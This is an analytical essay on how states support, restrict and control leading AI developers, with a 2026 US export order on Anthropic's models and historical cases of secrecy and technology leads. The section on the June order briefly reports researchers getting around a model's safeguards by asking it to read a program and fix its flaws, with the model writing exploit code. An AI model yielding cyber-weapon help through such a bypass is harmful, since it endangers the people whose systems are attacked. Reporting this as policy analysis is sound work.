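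Access to the same model doesn't give every developer the same amount of help. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users used up to $23,000 worth a day. Few universities or start-ups could afford that for a whole team. Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than the public does.

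Automation therefore makes a shortage of chips more damaging. In the square-root model, a follower with as many researchers as the leader but a quarter of its chips makes half as much progress. If AI does the research, the follower can also run only a quarter as many AI researchers, so it makes a quarter as much progress. A government that keeps chips from foreign rivals would then limit both their experiments and the AI that plans and runs them.

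## What does a state give a leading developer, and what does it take?

Chip controls help all American developers equally, but a state can also greatly help a single developer. It can pay for models that the developer never sells, protect the developer from foreign spies and make its research secret by law. In return, it may decide who can use the models and for what. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the US government gave Anthropic a defence contract, blacklisted it and forced its two best models offline for 18 days. Anthropic still shares the lead, so an American developer can evidently remain among the leaders without its government's favour.

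### What only a state can provide

American developers need public money less than one might expect. NASA's budget at the height of the Apollo programme was about 0.7% of American GDP. The same share of today's economy would be about $220 billion a year, less than a third of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. State money is attractive mainly because it doesn't have to earn a profit. A government can pay for a model that only its intelligence agencies will use, or for six months of safety tests.

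China has less private money to draw on, so public funds matter more there, though they aren't enormous. The national AI fund it set up in 2025 has 60 billion yuan, or about $8 billion. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts private AI investment in the US in 2025 at $285.9 billion.

| Support | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Grants for chip factories and research | A chip fund of 344 billion yuan (2024) and the AI fund (2025) |
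| Land and power | Four Energy Department sites offered for data centres in 2025, and faster permits | Cheaper electricity from some local governments for data centres that use Chinese chips |
| Contracts | Defence contracts worth up to $200 million each | Local governments and public hospitals that adopted DeepSeek's models in 2025 |
| Visas | Work visas, with a $100,000 fee on many new ones from September 2025 | A new visa for young scientists and engineers from October 2025 |
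| Action against rivals | Sanctions and the Entity List | A list of "unreliable" foreign companies, which can lose the right to trade with China |

The US defence contracts are small compared with commercial sales. Even the full $200 million is about a quarter of 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue. The access a contract brings to classified networks, and to problems that no private customer has, can be worth more than the money.

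Counter-intelligence is harder to buy. A company can hire security engineers, but it can't tap a foreign spy's phone or charge a thief with a crime. It also can't legally break into a rival's network to see how far the rival has got, as an intelligence agency might. A state could therefore tell its leading developer how large the lead is once any models that rivals have withheld are counted.

A state can also reduce the supply of foreign researchers as easily as increase it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's finding that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the US has fallen by 89% since 2017. For a leader that depends on a few thousand people worldwide, a restrictive visa policy may do more damage than a subsidy can offset.

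### American secrecy laws

A company can protect a secret against people who take it improperly. A state can also forbid the owner to reveal it.

Under the order that has governed classification since 2009, US officials can classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had it produced or otherwise controls it. Paying for a developer's research therefore lets the government classify more of it. Officials could classify a training method that OpenAI developed under a Pentagon contract, but not the same method if OpenAI developed it with its own money.

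Nuclear weapons are an exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes information about their design secret even if a private person works it out from public sources. Congress would have to pass a new law to treat AI the same way.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to private inventions, but only if their owners apply for a patent. If a defence agency decides that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation but can go to prison for disobeying. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The law does little to constrain a leading AI developer, which has little reason to patent a training method and can avoid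 the law by not applying.

Export law is more useful to the government because it covers unpatented private technology. It also applies inside the US. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the US as an export to that person's home country. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled code to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the company has exported it to India and may need a licence. The rule doesn't cover releases to permanent residents or material that is already public, such as published papers.

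The rule matters only for technology the government has decided to control. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added to the control list the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule without replacing it.

The Commerce Department can still act without a list by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In June 2026 the department used one on an AI model for the first time.

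### China's counterparts

China's secrecy laws give officials more control over people. Under its state secrets law, revised in 2024, employees with access to secrets need permission to travel abroad and face restrictions for a time after they leave their jobs. Anyone who makes an invention in China must get a secrecy review before applying for a patent abroad.

The Chinese government also keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies can't export freely. In 2020, while the US was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok, China added content-recommendation algorithms to the catalogue. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese export law.

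Some limits on AI staff are less formal. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the US. The Information reported the same month that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. DeepSeek gives away its weights and describes its methods in papers, so these limits protect what its staff know but haven't published. They may also encourage ambitious founders to leave China early, before officials consider them important enough to stop. The US government has no general power to stop a private researcher from travelling abroad.

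Since 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering them to the Chinese public. Compliance Week argues that Beijing would need to add very little to this system to decide which finished models may leave the country.

### Paying a developer not to sell

Most importantly, state backing can let a developer keep its best model to itself. A company that depends on sales can rarely wait long to release one. Anthropic began selling a public version of Claude Mythos Preview less than three months after announcing the model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Woodward and Rogoyski think the need to raise money for training drives developers to keep releasing slightly better models.

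A government could remove much of this pressure fairly cheaply. Withholding a model that would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10% costs the company about $8 billion a year, which is less than 1% of the US defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. Replacing all of Anthropic's revenue would take about 8% of that budget.

A government also has its own reasons to prefer secrecy. A model that finds unknown flaws in a rival's software is more useful to an intelligence agency if the rival doesn't know the model exists. Withholding the model also keeps followers from distilling it.

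Followers could still distil other developers' models, so the government would have to pay every developer near the frontier, or order them all not to sell. The companies would lose the feedback they get from customers, and the country would lose whatever the model could have added to its economy.

Anthropic already withholds some of what it builds from the public. By September it was selling Claude Fable 5.1 to everyone but limiting the less restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Trailing developers can still distil the public version unless a government restricts that version too, as the US briefly did in June.

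### The June 2026 order

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked agencies to develop classified tests for frontier models. Developers could also volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licences, as Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, explains. (Martijn Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and security.)

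A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. American and British government testers had examined it before release.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and runs its models, but it also develops competing ones. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreigner anywhere, including its own foreign employees. The department gave the company 90 minutes to act, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026).

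Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

**The government's reasons.** The letter did not give details of the security concern. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the fullest public account, which came from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said a trusted partner of both sides had shown that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get something close to a working cyber weapon. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused. A senior official also blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Tech Policy Press mentions another possible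 reason, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, but that report relies on a single source.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It says the flaws the model found were minor and already known. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also reports that in one case Fable 5 wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and that every model Anthropic tested could do this, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

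On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and let the company's foreign employees use it again. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to approve the model and "strengthen America's lead", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

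By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The settlement fits Anthropic's account better than Sacks's, because a filter aimed mainly at one technique would hardly have satisfied officials who thought the model itself was a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein also notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But the government has never published its evidence, and Anthropic had a strong interest in making the problem sound small.

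### What the order cost

Customers who had built Fable 5 into their work lost access without warning. One of them, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June and told the court that losing access threatened its survival. After the model returned, the new filter blocked harmless programming requests more often.

Anthropic gave the government more influence over later releases. It promised early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to help officials test them, and a significant amount of compute for government research. These commitments expanded on almost two years of work with official testers.

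The order also made Anthropic's planned share sale riskier. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would price its shares before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to tell investors that the government could switch off its main product at short notice. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing its next model.

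The order helped the American lead as a whole in one small way. For 18 days, Chinese developers couldn't distil Fable 5, although they could keep using older models. But foreign customers learned that Washington can cut them off overnight. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear like this. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, expected customers in Europe and Asia to look for more reliable suppliers, including makers of Chinese open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever a government decides.

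Applying the order to Anthropic's own staff could have slowed the leader directly. Rozenshtein points out that such a rule can keep foreign researchers away from the model they need to repair. A lasting rule would be worse, because a developer whose research depends on its best model would have to split its staff by nationality, and the foreign staff would fall behind or leave.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

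The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Copying a model's weights to another country is clearly an export, but somebody in Paris who uses Claude sends a question to a server and gets back an answer, without ever receiving the weights or the source code.

The Commerce Department could defend its order in two ways. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, such as those that help someone build cyberattack tools. Harvard Law Review considers the argument that access amounts to release because foreigners could distil the model.

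Existing rules weaken both arguments. The letter required a licence for the models, not for particular dangerous answers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export law, and has said that potential access to technology doesn't amount to releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make sharing a chatbot's answers one either.

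In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the law didn't already cover it. Because the government lifted the order less than three weeks after imposing it, the threat of such an order remains useful. Even if courts would eventually have rejected the order, a developer with a lead of a few months can't wait years for a ruling.

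### The Pentagon dispute

The June order came during a separate dispute over military use. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept. The company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

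On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers who might sabotage or manipulate what they sell.

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might restrict its product during an operation. It cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and its safeguards. It also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch".

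Two courts reached opposite results under the two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can create a risk by restricting its product, even if it does so openly and with good intentions. It added that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, so the Pentagon would depend on the company's choices even without a kill switch.

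The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law covered only deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the government's demands or be officially labeled a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October.

Supporters of the Pentagon think Lin gave too little weight to the military's need for certainty. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, but a weaker one for forbidding contractors to use Claude in non-military work.

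Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). If so, the company lost at least ten times the maximum value of its defence contract. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). In June, a presidential memo had barred AI suppliers from disabling or changing models that soldiers depend on unless the government approves.

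### Profit, power and caution

A company and a state want different things from a lead. A company seeks profit, and its owners can lose no more than the company is worth, even if its product does far more damage to other people. A state has to deal with harm to its whole population. But it also cares about its power relative to other states, so it may accept a danger because it thinks a rival's victory would be worse.

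A simple calculation shows how these aims affect caution. Suppose that a decision-maker can go ahead with a risky model or wait. Going ahead brings a gain G if all goes well and a loss L if there is a disaster, which has probability p. Going ahead is better than waiting if

(1 − p)G > pL

or, rearranged, if p is less than G/(G + L). The numbers below are invented.

| Decision-maker | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Highest risk it would accept |
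|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| State without a serious rival | 20 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| State that dreads a rival's victory | 2,000 | 10,000 | 17% |

The state without a rival counts its citizens' benefits as well as the company's profit, so its gain is twice as large as the company's. It is still far more careful than the company because it also counts everyone's losses. The state that fears a rival counts the same losses but accepts more risk than the company, because its gain includes keeping the rival from winning. State backing therefore makes a leader more careful or more reckless depending on how hostile the states are to each other and how close the rival is.

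By Anthropic's account, the US government has been both too cautious and not cautious enough. The Commerce Department was more cautious than the company when it took Fable 5 off the market, while the Pentagon insisted on uses for which Anthropic thought AI wasn't reliable enough. The appeals court gave a reason for the Pentagon's attitude when it refused to suspend the designation in the spring. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the military's need for AI during a war.

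Neither side fits its description perfectly. Anthropic gave up government business by refusing the Pentagon's terms, which a company interested only in profit might not have done. Officials, for their part, may use their powers for political ends that have little to do with the national interest, and Lin's ruling is evidence of that danger. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues for judging limits on access partly by whether they give the government political leverage over companies.

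### One national project or several companies

A state could merge several companies into one project instead of supporting them separately. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI. That June, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the government would be running such a project by about 2027 or 2028. The US has so far kept several competing suppliers. Its Genesis Mission, which the Energy Department started in November 2025, gives researchers access to government supercomputers and data but leaves the leading companies separate.

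**Speed.** Researchers in a merged project could share secrets that their companies now hide from one another. In Bostrom's model with five necessary ideas, two secretive teams of ten researchers would need about 20 months on average before one had all five, while a single team of 20 would need about 14. If only one idea were necessary, merging would make no difference, because 20 people would find it just as quickly in one team or two. Two equal companies could also combine their chips for a training run twice as large, a size each would otherwise take about six months to reach at the usual growth of training compute.

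The merger could easily use up those months. Staff would have to move, managers would argue about whose methods to keep, and some researchers would refuse to work for the military. A merged project also makes one choice where several companies would make different ones. If two companies choose independently and each has an even chance of picking the right approach, at least one will pick it 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a merged project. The case for merging to gain speed is therefore strongest when everyone already knows what to build and mainly needs more chips.

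**Security.** A state can guard one project more closely than three companies, and spies have fewer places to attack. If each of three companies had a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year, the chance that at least one did would be 27%. A merged project would be safer if its own risk were below that. But a thief who broke into it would get all three companies' best ideas, and rival states would try harder to break in. A government could also get some of the benefit by paying all three companies to meet the same security standard.

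**Concentrated power.** If a country centralised AI development in a single project, whoever controlled it would have the country's most capable AI and no domestic competitor to check them. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that centralising would probably be a mistake, largely for this reason, and were unsure whether it would improve security or reduce racing. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar added that a leader who can replace soldiers and officials with AI no longer needs their cooperation. People who might have refused an illegal order would then have less power to stop it.

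A merged project does have one advantage for caution, because if it paused, only foreign rivals could overtake it, not other American companies. Even so, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

The Pentagon dispute is a reason to keep several AI companies. Anthropic could refuse the military's terms because its business didn't depend on the military. The Pentagon could replace most of its classified use of Claude within about six months. If the country had only one developer, a refusal would have left the military with nothing comparable, and a government would be unlikely to leave that choice to the developer. But if the government can punish each company that refuses, as Henderson feared, they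 may all end up accepting the same terms.

### A single leader or wide use in China

China has the legal powers to build a single national champion, but Beijing has mostly chosen to spread AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets of more than 70% use of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan covers industry, science, consumption and public services, among other areas, and supports open-source AI. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* finds a similar practical outlook in talks with Americans, where Chinese policymakers focus on existing issues such as chip restrictions and content rules.

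The government has also let many developers compete. In 2017 it named a "national team" of technology companies and gave each a different field, such as driverless cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which didn't exist then, later became more important to frontier AI than most of the team. Chinese developers build on one another's open models, so a rule that kept the best model secret could slow the other developers down.

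Beijing still wants to lead, and its 2017 plan aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It comes closer to backing a champion in chips, because limits on Nvidia's imports help Huawei most. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Washington also came to combine two aims, supporting its own companies' work on advanced AI and slowing China's.

China may prefer wide use partly because it is behind, since a follower loses less than a leader by giving models away. Woodward and Rogoyski warn countries relying on Chinese open-weight models that Beijing could restrict later versions, for instance if somebody used the models to attack Chinese interests. If a Chinese company took the lead, Beijing would have the same reasons as Washington to keep the company's best model at home.

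## How did earlier state-backed technology leads end?

Governments have often tried to keep a technology from their rivals, with mixed results. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb 49 months after the United States did. Academics rediscovered encryption methods two to six years after a British intelligence agency had found them in secret. Britain stayed ahead of the US in cotton-spinning machinery for almost two decades. China began trying to build Western-style jet engines in the 1970s and still hasn't matched the best ones. Secrecy failed in all four cases, but rivals that had the ideas could still need years to get the equipment and practice to use them.

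### The atomic bomb

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that a uranium nucleus can split. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that this might lead to a bomb, and early in 1939 he asked colleagues in America, Britain and France to stop publishing research on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway that spring, and Szilard's effort collapsed. American physicists began to withhold such papers systematically only in 1940, when a committee started screening them for the journals.

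This self-censorship may have helped keep German physicists from using graphite in their reactors. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to hold back a measurement showing that pure graphite would work, and the Germans, whose own measurements made graphite look unsuitable, relied on scarce heavy water instead. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals no longer carried papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

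The Manhattan Project hid its work better from Germany and from the US Congress than from the Soviet Union. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, fewer than 0.1% of the project's employees were Soviet spies, but they passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, mostly out of political conviction. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. The leaders of the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed, and having two sources reassured them that the design was genuine.

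The US government itself gave away more. Five days after bombing Hiroshima, it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the bomb project had worked. Officials hoped a single report would make clear what former staff could and couldn't discuss. The Soviets used the report as a checklist of problems to solve and as a textbook for thousands of engineers.

A bomb also needs fuel, which spies couldn't send in useful amounts. The Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore, and separating bomb-grade uranium from the poor ore the Soviets had would have been slow and expensive. The stolen design let them use plutonium instead, which they could make from that ore in a reactor. But their first large reactor didn't start up until June 1948. The design had reached Moscow in 1945, so for most of the 49 months the Soviets had the design but not enough plutonium to build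 it.

Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway estimates that without them the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two to three years later than it did. Michael Gordin thinks it is an open question whether spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen information so laboriously, but he accepts that it saved "much uncertainty". Holloway's estimate seems more likely, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. If he is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American lead from four years to about six or seven.

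The US expected its nuclear monopoly to last longer than it did. In July 1949, a month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The US kept a large lead even after the monopoly ended, with about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 to the Soviet Union's five or so.

### Secret and public cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key encryption removes this step. The recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encode a message, and keeps a second key that decodes it.

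The best-known method, RSA, can be shown with small numbers. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, multiplies them and publishes the result, 33, along with the number 3. To send the number 4, the sender works out 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. The 7 is the private key. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily calculate it, but nobody has a practical way to find it with ordinary computers if the primes are hundreds of digits long.

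Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, found these methods first and kept them secret.

| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | James Ellis, GCHQ, 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, 1976 | 6 years |
| RSA (in a slightly different form at GCHQ) | Clifford Cocks, GCHQ, 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
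| A way to agree on a key in public | Malcolm Williamson, GCHQ, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way to break codes | IBM, 1974 | Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

Cocks later said the discovery took him half an hour. GCHQ made little practical use of it at the time, partly because computers were too slow, and revealed it only in 1997. By then American companies had built a business on the public version.

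Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. This technique works out a cipher's key by comparing how small changes to a message alter the coded text. IBM's researchers discovered it while designing a cipher for the US government and kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which already knew of it. The lead probably lasted longer partly because few people outside intelligence agencies were studying how to break such ciphers in the 1970s.

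The US government also tried to slow the open researchers. In July 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, that publishing cryptography could break export law. Hellman presented his group's work at a conference that autumn anyway. In 1978 officials put a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months after protests. The NSA later persuaded many researchers to send it their papers before publication, but this did little to stop the field from growing.

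US export controls on encryption lasted longer. The government classed strong encryption as a munition, and in the 1990s companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 computers. Foreign customers therefore had good reason to buy elsewhere. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the US.

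The controls also had to stop text from crossing borders. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which people could legally export and scan back into a computer abroad. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions and let companies sell strong encryption to most countries after a review.

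### British textile machinery

In the 18th century, Britain tried to keep its machines and skilled workers from leaving the country. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) lists textile laws passed for this purpose from 1695 to 1786, along with others for metalworking, glass and pottery. *Economic Independence and the Encouragement of Manufactures* (Garmon) explains that the penalties were heavier for emigrating than for exporting a machine. Manufacturers often built machines from experience instead of drawings, so a skilled worker was worth more to a foreign investor than machine parts.

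Samuel Slater's case shows why. He learned how cotton-spinning machines worked as an apprentice in an English mill, then left for America in 1789 disguised as a farmer, according to the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater*. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island businessman, had already bought machinery based on the English inventor Richard Arkwright's designs but couldn't get it to work, according to the New England Historical Society's *Flashback Photo Sam Slater Wildly Successful Startup 1790*. Slater had a mill running for him within about a year. Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so Britain's lead over the US had lasted 19 years. The laws don't explain all of that lead, because for much of the period Americans had little money for factories and were fighting a war.

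More than 100,000 people, many of them skilled textile workers, sailed from Ulster to the US between 1783 and 1812. Smugglers took machines apart and labelled them as farm equipment, or sent them through Ireland, where the rules were looser. Six government departments shared enforcement and often disagreed about whom the laws covered. Traders could buy insurance against discovery, according to the blog post *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, which draws on Jeremy's research.

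France was just as persistent, and kept recruiting British workers and acquiring machines despite the ban, according to *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer*, a history of the rivalry between the two countries. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* found that mechanised cotton spinning grew faster in the parts of the French Empire that the Napoleonic Wars sheltered most from British trade. These regions could evidently get the technology despite Britain's ban, and competition from cheaper British goods had held them back more than the ban had.

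Britain let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and dropped its ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Jeremy concludes that the policy had become contradictory and impossible to enforce. According to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*, many British industrialists had opposed it because it lost them customers and encouraged other countries to develop their own machines. Nvidia now makes much the same argument against export controls on chips.

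Getting the technology didn't guarantee success, however. The Society for Establishing Useful Manufactures, which Alexander Hamilton supported, imitated British machines and methods on a large scale in New Jersey, but abandoned its factory in 1796 after widespread mismanagement. Berg and Hudson doubt that superior skills explain Britain's industrial lead, which they call short-lived. They give more weight to its dominance of Atlantic trade, including the slave trade, an advantage that emigrants couldn't take to America.

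### Fighter jets and their engines

Some of Slater's knowledge was tacit, the kind people gain through practice and can't fully write down. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that such knowledge now protects advanced weapons better than secrecy does. Its main comparison is between two attempts to copy a rival's best weapon.

Germany needed three to five years to match HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete in 1906, and it could use steel and chemical expertise from its civilian industries. China set out in the late 1990s to build a stealth fighter like the American F-22. It had the wreck of a stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia, help from Russian engineers, and about 50 terabytes of data hackers had taken from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. Its J-20 entered service in 2017, 12 years after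 the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it clearly inferior.

They attribute the difference to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 by the 2010s, and each can interfere with others in ways no blueprint records. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. More than 6,000 engineers worked on America's F-35, so a spy or defector could pass on only a fraction of what they knew.

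Even the original owner can lose tacit knowledge. When the US government needed more of a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, it had few records of how to make it, and most of the experts had left. Making it again took ten years and more than $90 million. The air force found in 2017 that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

Engines have been China's hardest problem. In 1976, Rolls-Royce sold it the rights and machinery to make the Spey engine. Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues report in *Powering Proliferation* that both sides expected production to start in about ten years, but China's own version came off the line only in 2013. They put China's usual lag in jet engines at roughly 30 years. Chinese engines lasted at best a quarter as long as Western ones, and Chinese factories still depended on imported machine tools for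 the most complex parts. China had also stolen manufacturing secrets but could make little use of them.

Gilli and Gilli's comparison probably exaggerates how much harder copying has become. Britain built HMS Dreadnought in little more than a year, while the US took about 20 years to develop the F-22. Relative to those times, Germany was slow to copy the Dreadnought, and China took about as long to copy the F-22 as the US had taken to develop it. But the commercial imitators that Mansfield studied usually needed less time than the originator, even though most of them had less stolen information than China.

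Some political scientists also object that a determined state can overcome these obstacles. Mauro Gilli replied in an interview with Gady that China had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade and its best one still exploded in ground tests. China has since made progress, and its growing J-20 fleet now flies mainly with Chinese engines. However, the two upgraded J-20s seen at a rehearsal on 4 December still had the older type of engine (Newdick 2026, *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*). China began developing the more powerful WS-15 engine almost 30 years ago, and it is unclear how many are in service.

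### Controls on Cold War exports

If a rival can steal a design but can't make the parts, it helps to withhold the machines that make them. In 1949 the US and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to do this to the Soviet bloc. Its members agreed on lists of goods they wouldn't sell, including weapons, computers and precision machine tools. CoCom wasn't based on a treaty, so each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

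The US Navy had developed propellers that made its submarines much quieter, and export controls helped keep the Soviet Union from copying them for a time. A spy ring led by John Walker, a navy officer, helped the Soviets learn how to manufacture the propellers, according to Gilli and Gilli, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's export rules by selling the Soviet Union suitable machines and the computers to control them. Soviet submarines became quieter, though some of the improvement had begun before the machines arrived.

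In computing, the Soviet bloc decided in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360, which IBM had announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling its next series. A follower that starts copying a product after its release, and then takes years to manufacture it, will always be at least one generation behind.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. It had probably slowed the Soviets most where a few Western companies made something the Soviets couldn't make themselves. It depended on all of those companies complying, as American chip controls now depend on ASML and TSMC.

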